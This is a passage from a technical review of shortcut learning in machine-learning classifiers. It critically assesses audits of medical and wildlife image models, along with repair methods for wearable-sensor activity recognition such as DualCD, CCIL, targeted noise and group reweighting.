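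Adversarial training also brought the features of the training participants and the unseen person closer together on PAMAP2 and REALDISP, but hardly at all on MHEALTH, where accuracy improved least. This fits with personal differences causing errors, but it doesn't show which differences mattered. The discriminator can only make the extractor ignore differences that occur among the training participants.

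### What a leave-one-subject-out test misses

If all the participants are students, a leave-one-subject-out test estimates how well the classifier will work for another student. Speed and activity are related in the same way for each student left out as for the students in training, so a classifier that relies on speed as a shortcut scores well every time.

A subject-wise split can also miss a shortcut when the participants vary. In Little's example, all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients. A model could diagnose new participants by signs of age and score well on every subject-wise fold. The mPower analysis reduced this risk by using only men and matching patients to controls by age. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) offers a separate permutation method for measuring the influence of characteristics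 such as age and gender.

Participants in one dataset usually also share a laboratory, a device and a script. To check whether a model depends on these, developers have to hold out whole laboratories, devices or scripts rather than individual people. Varoquaux describes one brain-imaging study that held out entire sites and another that tested for reliance on movement. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so a model might estimate age from movement. The researchers tested their model on people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. For activity recognition, an equivalent test set would contain unseen people, with walks and runs that cover the same range of speeds, although there may be few recordings of fast walks and slow runs.

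## Audits of medical and wildlife image classifiers

A network can recognize the hospital that took an X-ray or the location of a wildlife camera, just as it can recognize the wearer of a sensor. If a disease or an animal is more common at some sites than others, recognizing the site helps predict the label. Researchers have audited image classifiers to find out whether they rely on such cues and whether this explains their failures at new sites.

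A full audit has three steps. Researchers first test the classifier on images from a site that supplied no training data. They then look for the parts of the image that drive the output, often with a *saliency map*, which highlights the most influential pixels. Finally, they alter or remove the suspected cue and check whether the output changes. For this last step, they can use tools such as RoentMod, which synthetically modifies chest X-rays.

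An audit can support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The cue is present. It predicts the label in the training data, and a network can extract it from the image.
2. The classifier uses the cue. Changing the cue while leaving the rest of the input alone changes the output.
3. The cue causes errors in the new domain. Accuracy there improves when researchers remove the cue or break its link to the label in the training data.

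A fall in accuracy alone doesn't establish any of these. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that, even within one institution, a COVID-19 classifier's AUC dropped from 0.76 on one set of patients to 0.67 on another.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

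A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC can exceed both because it measures how often the network scores an image with pneumonia above one without it, and in about 73% of such pairs the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUC of 0.861.

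Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore reflects an inflated score at the training hospitals. In Indiana, the joint network scored higher than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725), although the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of the hospital cue by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

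| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks clearly used the hospital when the hospital predicted the label. The evidence that this lowered their performance in Indiana is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the most skewed set (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. In the most skewed sets, 99% of the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, so the networks were trained on less varied examples of the disease. The same design would suit activity recognition, where researchers could vary the share of runs that come from young adults while keeping the total number of runs constant.

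A separate network correctly identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It often used the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors.

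### COVID-19 and the source of the images

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Many of the groups had taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

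DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not generalize any better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They ran this test because journals might print unusually clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and might include patients whose lungs looked normal.

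Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left-or-right markers and the image edges. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size produced much smaller changes. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

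These edits show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position. DeGrave and colleagues did not measure whether accuracy in Spain recovered without these cues, so the edits don't show how much of the loss there came from either one. The difference in positioning appeared in both datasets, so the cues may also have produced some correct answers in Spain, and passing a test at an outside hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut.

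Later work suggests that the problem depends on how researchers assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. According to *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026), a systematic review judged none of 62 COVID-19 imaging models clinically usable, because of methodological flaws or bias, which include problems other than shortcuts.

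### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air that makes a lung collapse, and doctors commonly treat it with a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a network trained on NIH X-rays to detect this and other conditions. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labeled the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

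Pneumothorax cases without a chest drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The target domain here is patients at the same hospital before treatment. Zech and colleagues had pointed out that a classifier relying on a shortcut like this might do well at every new hospital, since all of them use drains, yet have little clinical use.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the cases with drains to have more accurate labels, and the collapsed lungs in those cases might also have been easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provided stronger evidence: models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even among images labeled as having no pneumothorax. But some of those lungs might have only partly recovered, which could also raise the score. Editing the drain out of the image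 would be a more direct test.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Camera traps are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one place, so each camera's background barely changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on ten sites and tested it on new images from those sites and from nine others. They then repeated the test with images cropped to the animal.

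| | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the background, so if background caused the whole gap in error rates between familiar and new sites, cropping should nearly eliminate it. The gap halved, from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error rate at familiar sites also more than halved, probably in part because the animal now filled the frame. Moving to a new site roughly tripled the odds of error with or without cropping.

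Other differences between sites must therefore matter. The cameras differed in type and lighting, and some animals appeared in poses absent from the training images. Beery and colleagues found a similar overall mix of species at the familiar and new sites, so the mix probably explains little of the drop in accuracy. Adding images from the same ten sites helped only slightly. Accuracy on cropped images from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

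The main experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) never placed the same animal on a different background, but people often cite the paper as evidence that networks recognize animals by background. This is partly because it opens with illustrative photographs of cows on a beach that a classifier failed to recognize. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributed failures in new regions to both changed backgrounds and species absent from the training data. Researchers still use the 2018 images to test models on new regions, as in *WildIng* (2026).

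### Age, sex and race in medical images

Neural networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, so a disease classifier could use these traits as cues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston (*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, 2023; published in a journal as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024). For each model, they measured how well a simple classifier could predict a demographic trait from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes for each image. They also measured the *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups in the rate at which the model missed disease.

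The fairness gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Models that encoded a trait more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognizing X-rays with no abnormality, and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax.

This is consistent with demographic shortcuts but doesn't prove them. Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode a trait without using it. Older patients may also have different diseases, or signs that are harder to see. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels.

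Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with higher overall accuracy in Boston usually had higher accuracy elsewhere, but models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston did not reliably have smaller gaps elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and trait, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98, and it was negative in five. One model trained at Stanford wrongly labelled sick people healthy at almost the same rate for men and women there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than it had been at Stanford.

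Developers usually can't measure fairness at a hospital they have no data from. Yang and colleagues found that models chosen because they encoded demographic traits least had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than models chosen because they had the smallest gaps on data from the original hospitals. This suggests that the encoded traits contribute to the gaps, although models that encode them less may also differ in other ways.

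### Separating a demographic shortcut from biology

A model may also lose accuracy without information about age because the disease and aging have similar effects. Glaucoma and aging, for example, both change the optic disc at the back of the eye. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) designed an audit to distinguish this overlap from shortcuts in *foundation models*, large pretrained networks whose representations developers reuse for many tasks.

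Sharma trained a simple disease classifier on each model's representations, then estimated the directions that correspond to age and sex, removed them, and retrained the classifier. This lowered AUC in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 0.008 to 0.090.

Next, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, and in most tests of the same sex, so that these traits no longer predicted the disease. If the classifier had needed age only because it predicted the label, removing it should now cost nothing. If the disease looked like aging, the cost should remain. Removing any two directions can lower accuracy a little, so the audit subtracted the average cost of removing directions based on shuffled ages and sexes:

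excess cost = cost with real age and sex − average cost with shuffled age and sex

In PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset whose healthy people are younger than its patients, the excess disappeared after Sharma matched 79 pairs by age. In the other datasets, matching by both age and sex left no excess above 0.005, the smallest effect Sharma thinks the test can detect. Matching by age alone would have been misleading for two tasks, because it left an excess that came from sex differences.

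The test may still miss some real overlap between disease and aging. When Sharma deliberately added such an overlap to one eye model's features, the total cost rose from 0.022 to 0.125, but the excess after matching was only 0.007. The test was more sensitive on chest X-rays, where an added overlap produced an excess of 0.024.

Fine-tuning one model on the PAPILA dataset nearly doubled the strength of the link between age and glaucoma score among healthy eyes, while the model's AUC stayed the same. Sharma describes such links as shortcuts but did not test the classifiers at new hospitals. Glaucoma becomes more common with age in most populations, so a classifier that uses age might stay accurate elsewhere and still give healthy older people scores that are too high.

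### Knee X-rays and diet

A team at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or avoided refried beans. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the networks predicted bean avoidance with moderate accuracy. No known feature of the knee shows whether a person avoids beans, so the networks must have used something that happened to correlate with diet.

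Dartmouth Health mentions cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. The networks could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks mostly learned others. An earlier conference paper by members of the team, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), described shortcuts in predicting patient outcomes from X-rays.

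Diet is an implausible thing to predict from a knee X-ray, so this result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which cue the classifier used. Knee X-rays can also reveal something about a person's age, sex and weight, which may all correlate with diet. Those correlations might hold at other hospitals, but the link between diet and a particular scanner probably wouldn't.

### Pathology models and the medical center

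Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, and each laboratory has its own stains and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models and found that all strongly encoded the medical center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarizing this work, reports that a classifier could identify the center with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten models.

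The researchers also introduced a *robustness index*, which measures whether biology or the medical center has more influence on which images a model represents as similar. A score above 1 means biology has more influence, and only one of the ten models achieved this. A later analysis of 20 models, also summarized in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, again found none fully robust, though models with more training data tended to do better (a correlation of 0.69). The benchmark for that analysis, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centers, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

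The 2025 audit also examined the errors of cancer classifiers built on these models and traced them to images of other cancer types from the same center. For instance, a classifier might label a lung tumor as breast cancer because its slide resembles breast slides from that center. Most audits don't connect the center to particular mistakes in this way. But slides from one center may also come from similar patients. Scanning the same slide on several machines would give stronger evidence, because the tissue would stay the same.

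*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that finding hospital information in a representation doesn't show that a classifier relies on it. The review describes an experiment that suppressed this information in UNI, a pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the ability to detect disease therefore didn't require the hospital information. Even the small loss might not indicate a shortcut, because disease severity can differ between hospitals.

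### How strong the causal evidence is

The table grades each audit by the three claims.

| Audit and suspected cue | Present? | Used? | Caused errors in the new domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues: hospital | Yes | Yes, shown by changing pneumonia rates in training | Probably, but the Indiana results are imprecise |
| DeGrave and colleagues: markers and patient position | Yes | Yes, shown by editing images | Probably, but nobody measured the share of errors |
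| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues: chest drains | Yes | Probably, since scores are higher with a drain | Probably, but untreated cases may also be harder |
| Beery and colleagues: background | Yes, since species differ by site | Not tested separately | At most in part, since the gap survives cropping |
| Yang and colleagues: age, sex and race | Yes | Probably, from correlations across models | Not shown |
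| Sharma: age and sex | Yes | Yes, for simple classifiers on fixed representations | Not tested |
| Dartmouth Health: equipment, site and year | Yes | Probably, but body traits could also contribute | Not shown |
| *Current Pathology Foundation Models*: medical center | Yes | Probably, from the pattern of errors | Probably, from the same pattern |

None of the audits fully establishes the third claim. Zech and colleagues come closest because they changed the link between cue and label in the training data and then tested at another hospital. A larger outside test set could have made their result much more precise.

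### What audits can miss

Saliency maps are weak evidence without a further test. The knee networks also produced maps, but the highlighted areas could not have shown a patient's diet. Even a map that highlights the right place can mislead, because it shows which region a network uses but not which feature of that region. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and found that a glaucoma model might use the wrong feature within the correct region. DeGrave and colleagues tested their maps by editing the highlighted regions.

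Audits also give a poor estimate of how common shortcuts are, because researchers tend to choose systems that have failed or data that look suspicious. The COVID-19 networks had almost the worst possible training data. In Zech and colleagues' study, by contrast, networks trained at one hospital did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from their own hospital. Estimating how often natural shifts expose shortcuts requires comparisons across many datasets, chosen without regard to whether classifiers fail on them.

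Audits that sort test images by recorded attributes, such as age, sex or scanner, also miss any cue that nobody recorded, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. At Mount Sinai, the researchers noticed the inverted colors only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had learned to tell the departments apart.

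## Experiments that try to remove the shortcut

The audits of medical and wildlife images rarely showed that removing the suspected cue restores accuracy at a new site. Methods for repairing classifiers can provide this evidence. If a method blocks one spurious feature without changing the rest of training, and the failure goes away, that feature caused it.

Few methods meet these conditions. Most of them add a penalty to the loss, generate extra training examples or enlarge the network, and any of these changes can raise accuracy in a new domain without reducing the classifier's reliance on a shortcut. An unsuccessful repair is also hard to interpret, because the method may have failed to block the cue. An informative experiment therefore needs a control that disturbs training in a similar way without targeting the suspected feature.

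### Adding noise to one cue

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, used a similar design with colored digits. Their classifier had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the images, so a rule based on shape could score at most about 75%. Color agreed with the label in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, so a rule based on color would score 10% on the test.

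They first trained a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it, with a penalty that encourages each number to capture a separate property. One number turned out to control color and had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, the highest of all. During training, they then added noise to each number zⱼ in proportion to its correlation vⱼ with the label:

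noisy zⱼ = zⱼ + α · vⱼ · eⱼ

Here eⱼ is a random draw from a bell curve, and α sets the overall strength. The classifier had to predict the label from the noisy numbers and give nearly the same output for the clean ones.

Without noise, test accuracy was about 10%, as expected from a rule based on color. The targeted noise raised it to 65–70%. As a control, the researchers added equally strong noise to every number, and accuracy did not improve. Color received at least as much noise in the control, so the targeted noise must have worked by making color less reliable than shape. This is good evidence that reliance on color caused the failure.

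The method assumes that the feature most correlated with the label is the spurious one. That was true by construction here, but it may not hold for activity data. In the invented example of walking and running, the correlation with the label among young people is 0.95 for speed and 0.90 for the flight detector, so the method would disturb both almost equally. If the training data included as many older people as young people, the correlation for speed would fall to 0.82, and the method would add more noise to the flight detector, which is the core feature, than to speed.

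Results on medical images were less clear. Pal and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which a classifier must find tumors in slides from hospitals it was not trained on. With ordinary training, the classifier scored 95.6% on slides from the training hospitals and 81.6% on slides from new ones. With the targeted noise, it scored 95.4% and 83.3% (standard deviation 2.1 points for the new hospitals). Most of the gap remained, either because the method did not block the hospital cues or because something else caused most of the errors.

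### How DualCD recombines features

DualCD is the method that Liu and colleagues proposed against intra-class and inter-class interference. It starts from the list of features Z that a network computes for a window. A linear layer turns Z into a score M for each feature, and the scores determine two masks:

core mask = sigmoid(M), spurious mask = sigmoid(−M)

Z_core = core mask × Z, Z_spurious = spurious mask × Z

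The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴹ), converts any score M to a number between 0 and 1. The two masks always add up to 1, so the two parts add up to Z. A feature with a score of 2 goes 88% to the core part and 12% to the spurious part, and a feature with a score of 0 is split evenly. Liu and colleagues describe the masks as orthogonal and the parts as non-overlapping, but soft masks like these let the same feature appear in both parts.

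Nobody tells the network which features are spurious. It has to learn this from two kinds of artificial example, both of which keep the original window's label:

- **Within a class:** the window's core part plus the spurious part of another window with the same label.
- **Between classes:** the window's core part plus the core part of a window with a different label.

The loss is a weighted sum of the classification errors on the two kinds:

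L = λ · L_within + (1 − λ) · L_between

On three of the four datasets, λ = 0.5 worked best.

Swapping within a class breaks only the link between the core and spurious parts within that class. A student's run receives the spurious part of another run, which is also fast, so speed still predicts the label. DualCD also trains on one domain at a time and keeps no earlier recordings, so if the domains were age groups, it would never combine a young person's run with an older person's speed, the combination that would teach the network to ignore speed.

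The mixture between classes has a different problem. Let r be the core part of a run and w the core part of a walk. When the run is the original window, the classifier receives r + w with the label "running". When the walk is the original, it receives w + r, which is the same input, with the label "walking". If both cases are equally common, no classifier can be right more than half the time on these mixtures, and the lowest possible average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The published equations have this problem, but the released code may avoid it, for example by treating the two parts differently, so anyone building on the method should check the code.

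The equations suggest another reason the mixtures could help. Averaged over both labels, the loss is the same as if each mixture were labeled "half running, half walking". Training on the mixtures is therefore a form of Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and which Bento and colleagues found useful for activity recognition. Mixup discourages overfitting in general and does not need to identify a spurious feature.

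### DualCD's results

Liu and colleagues trained each model on about ten domains in sequence and measured its accuracy on all of them. The strongest competing method was DualCP, which also learns domains in sequence.

| Dataset | DualCP | DualCD | Gain in percentage points | Gain as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (30 smartphone users) | 0.830 | 0.857 | 2.6 | 3.16% |
| HHAR (9 users) | 0.733 | 0.779 | 4.6 | 6.29% |
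| ISRUC-S3 (sleep recordings) | 0.690 | 0.728 | 3.8 | 5.49% |
| Sleep-EDF (sleep recordings) | 0.721 | 0.746 | 2.5 | 3.43% |

The gains in the last column are relative to the rival method's accuracy, so they look larger than the differences in percentage points. The same network with no special method scored 0.824 on HAR and 0.730 on HHAR, so DualCP added very little and DualCD added a few points.

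In ablation tests across the four datasets, accuracy fell by up to 9.4% without the swap within classes, up to 8.5% without the mixture between classes and up to 14.1% without either. Replacing the masks with two small networks lowered accuracy by up to 8.4%. Each component therefore contributes to accuracy, but removing a component that only discouraged overfitting would cause similar drops.

Adding DualCD to DLinear, a simple linear model, raised accuracy on HAR from 0.474 to 0.788. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to DLinear's tendency to learn superficial features. But DualCD multiplies features by a mask computed from those same features, which makes a linear model nonlinear, so some of the gain could come from the extra flexibility.

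Training on one domain after another makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about shortcuts. A network trained this way tends to lose earlier skills as its weights change, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even if every feature is stable. On HHAR, the plain network lost an average of 26% of its best earlier accuracy on each domain, while DualCD lost 20%. DualCD may have lost less because it found stable features, or because its weights changed in less harmful ways. Training on all the domains at once would remove forgetting from the comparison.

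Liu and colleagues split each domain's windows into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, so every test domain was also a training domain. The models were never tested on the movements of an unfamiliar group of people, so the improvement does not show that DualCD would work for someone new.

The learned features raise a further doubt about DualCD. Using DLinear on HAR, Liu and colleagues measured how much the features of one activity differed across the ten domains. DualCD's core features differed more than the plain model's features. They interpret this as a sign that DualCD keeps patterns specific to each domain while preserving a stable core. But the masks were supposed to put domain-specific patterns in the other part, and a core feature, by definition, should have about the same distribution within an activity in every domain. The plain model's lower figure is not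 a sign of success either, since its accuracy was 47% and its features may be similar across domains because it learned little.

### CCIL and the concept matrix

Other methods for activity recognition do face unfamiliar people in their tests. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Sensor-Based Activity Recognition via Categorical Concept Invariant Learning*, start from how a network's last layer reaches its answer. The layer gives each activity a score by multiplying each feature zⱼ by a weight and adding up the products. Their method, CCIL, arranges the products in a table called the concept matrix, with a row for each feature j and a column for each activity k:

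Mⱼₖ = Wⱼₖ · zⱼ

For example, a feature with the value 2 and weights of 0.5 for running and −0.5 for walking contributes +1 to the running score and −1 to the walking score. Besides the usual loss, CCIL penalizes the squared distance between each window's matrix and the average matrix for its activity. It updates this average during training.

If the weights change slowly, the penalty for a window is approximately

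Σⱼ (zⱼ − average of zⱼ for that activity)² · (sum of squared weights on feature j)

The penalty therefore discourages the classifier from relying on features that vary a lot within an activity. It does not use domain labels, so it cannot separate variation between people from variation between one person's successive steps. It also favors any feature that happens to be consistent in the training data. Among the invented young people, the average speeds of walking and running are six standard deviations apart, while the flight detector's averages are about four apart, so CCIL would not favor the detector over speed.

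Xiong and colleagues tested CCIL on three datasets from wearable sensors. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups and tested on each group after training on the other three. The table gives average accuracy over the four tests, including results for DIVERSIFY (the best earlier method) and the two-branch framework described below.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (ERM) | DIVERSIFY | CCIL | Two-branch framework |
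|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSADS (8 people, 19 activities) | 80.3% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 93.9% |
| USC-HAD (14 people, 12 activities) | 69.7% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| PAMAP2 (9 people, 12 activities) | 77.1% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 84.1% |

A simpler penalty that ignores the weights and only pulls the features of each activity together reached 88.6% on DSADS. So most of CCIL's gain on that dataset came from tighter clusters, which could help against many kinds of variation.

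The averages hide large differences between groups of people. On PAMAP2, ordinary training scored 90.0% on one group and 55.8% on another. CCIL scored 93.8% and 63.8% on the same groups, so the gap shrank only from 34 points to 30. All the participants were between 23 and 31 years old, so old age cannot explain the gap. Each group had only two or three people, so one unusual participant could account for much of the difference, but nobody has identified which features of that person's movement misled the models.

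### Separating the activity from the person

The two-branch framework comes from the paper in which Xiong and colleagues compared the running signals of men and women. That paper shares authors with CCIL, and the two report the same figures for the methods they both tested, so they are not independent evidence. After a shared first layer, the network splits into one branch that learns to recognize the activity and another that learns to recognize the domain, such as which group of people a window came from. Only the activity branch is needed after training.

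A penalty discourages the branches from carrying the same information. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only when two sets of features are independent. Xiong and colleagues chose a simpler linear setting, which adds up the squared covariances between the two branches' features. This sum can be zero even if the branches depend on each other in a nonlinear way. For instance, a number spread evenly around zero is uncorrelated with its square.

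The framework also creates artificial domains. For each window, it takes the mean μ and spread σ of a feature over time and replaces them with unusual values, μ′ and σ′:

new feature = σ′ · (feature − μ) / σ + μ′

A second penalty encourages the activity branch to give similar features before and after the rescaling. The rescaling may come closer to blocking a speed shortcut than anything in DualCD or CCIL, because the spread of many motion features depends on how vigorously someone moves. It doesn't change the rhythm of the movement, so the network could still use step frequency.

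On DSADS, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 88.4% without the artificial domains and to 87.0% without the independence penalty. Two earlier methods of altering the mean and spread reached 90.3% and 90.6%. These results would fit a shortcut based on the strength of movement, but Xiong and colleagues did not test whether the repaired network had become less sensitive to strength, and other details of their results suggest a different explanation.

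In DSADS, everyone ran on a treadmill at 8 km/h (2.2 m/s), so differences in running speed could not have misled the classifier on the dataset where the method gained the most. The paper also singles out standing and standing still in an elevator, two activities that don't involve a gait, where the number of confused windows fell from 53 to 5.

On USC-HAD and PAMAP2, CCIL did as well as the two-branch framework without separating causal from non-causal features. The causal design may still matter on some data, but these scores are not evidence that it was necessary. When the sensor moved to a part of the body absent from training, accuracy was 30.6% with ordinary training, 38.7% with CCIL and 39.1% with the two-branch framework, so both methods left most errors in place. Removing a spurious feature could solve only part of this problem, because a sensor on the arm records little of what the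 legs do on an exercise bike.

### Leaving out part of the signal

A network cannot use a property that has been deleted from its input, however it is trained. *GenHAR* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes phase in this way. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where in its cycle it begins), and the model receives only the amplitudes.

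The model was trained on one of four activity datasets and tested on another, for all 12 ordered pairs. Average accuracy was 81.4% with amplitude alone, 74.5% with amplitude and phase, and 50.2% with phase alone. Since adding phase lowered accuracy, something about phase must have interfered with the model's learning or with its use on new data.

Phase does not look much like a shortcut, though. A window can begin at any point in a stride, so the phase of a single channel mostly reflects where the recording was cut and probably helps little in predicting the activity, even in the source domain. The model may have fitted random details of phase, or mixed phase into its useful features, as in the theory of feature contamination. Phase differences between channels could carry more information, for example about how the phone was turned.

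The amplitudes contain both the step frequency and the strength of the movement, so the model could still rely on speed. A repair can therefore improve results between datasets by seven points without removing the best-known suspected shortcut.

### Giving more weight to rare groups

Group reweighting is a more general approach that changes how much each training example counts. In the invented set of 1,000 windows, giving the four groups of activity and speed equal total weight makes each of the 50 minority windows count ten times as much and each of the others about half as much. The rule "fast means running" is then right for only half of the weighted data, so training no longer favors it.

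Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, goes further and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over f: the largest average loss of f in any group

Both approaches need to know which group each example belongs to. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this requirement by training one network, then training a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. This works only if most of those examples contradict the cue.

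Reweighting also needs such examples to exist. Pal and colleagues varied how often color matched the label in their digits and measured accuracy on test images where the match was different:

| Training images in which color matches the label | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74% | 67% | 27% | 0% |
| JTT | 56% | 54% | 61% | 0% |
| Targeted noise | 70% | 70% | 72% | 70% |

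JTT helped a great deal when color matched the label in 90% of training images, because it could give more weight to the other 10%. At 100%, there were no such images to reweight, and it failed completely. Targeted noise still worked because it assumes in advance that the most predictive feature is spurious. Nobody could have learned that from the training data, since color was right every time. An activity classifier trained only on students has much the same problem, because its training set contains few or no slow runs to reweight.

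Even when the examples exist, the benefit varies greatly with the setup. The next table compares worst-group accuracy in two papers, the second of which is *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025).

| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, pretrained network | 72.6% | 86.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
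| Li and colleagues, trained from scratch | 32.2% | 32.9% | 50.5% | 42.1% |

A pretrained network already has features for recognizing birds, so reweighting mostly has to change how it uses them. A network trained from scratch must learn what a waterbird looks like, and it cannot learn much from the 56 images of waterbirds on land, however heavily they are weighted. Li and colleagues also chose their settings without looking at worst-group accuracy, which makes the test harder but closer to a case where nobody knows what the cue is.

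When reweighting works, it shows that the training data contained enough information to learn a better rule. Its success is weaker evidence about which cue caused the failure, because rare examples can differ from common ones in several ways. For example, if most of the slow runs come from one person, giving those runs more weight also gives more weight to everything else about that person.

Group DRO had mixed results in activity recognition. When Xiong and colleagues tested it on people not in the training data, it scored higher than ordinary training on DSADS (85.9%) but slightly lower on USC-HAD (67.6%) and PAMAP2 (76.0%). These tests did not group windows by activity and speed, so they provide little evidence about whether group DRO would remove a speed shortcut.

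### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) can show whether the original network had already learned the core feature, which reweighting the whole training process cannot. DFR freezes every layer except the last, then retrains that layer on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The frozen layers cannot learn anything new, so if accuracy on the minority group recovers, the core feature must have been available in the network already, and the old last layer gave it too little weight.

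This outcome would fit the simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which some neurons learned the exclusive-or signal while others still carried the spurious feature. It would count against the strongest form of simplicity bias, in which the network barely learns the harder feature.

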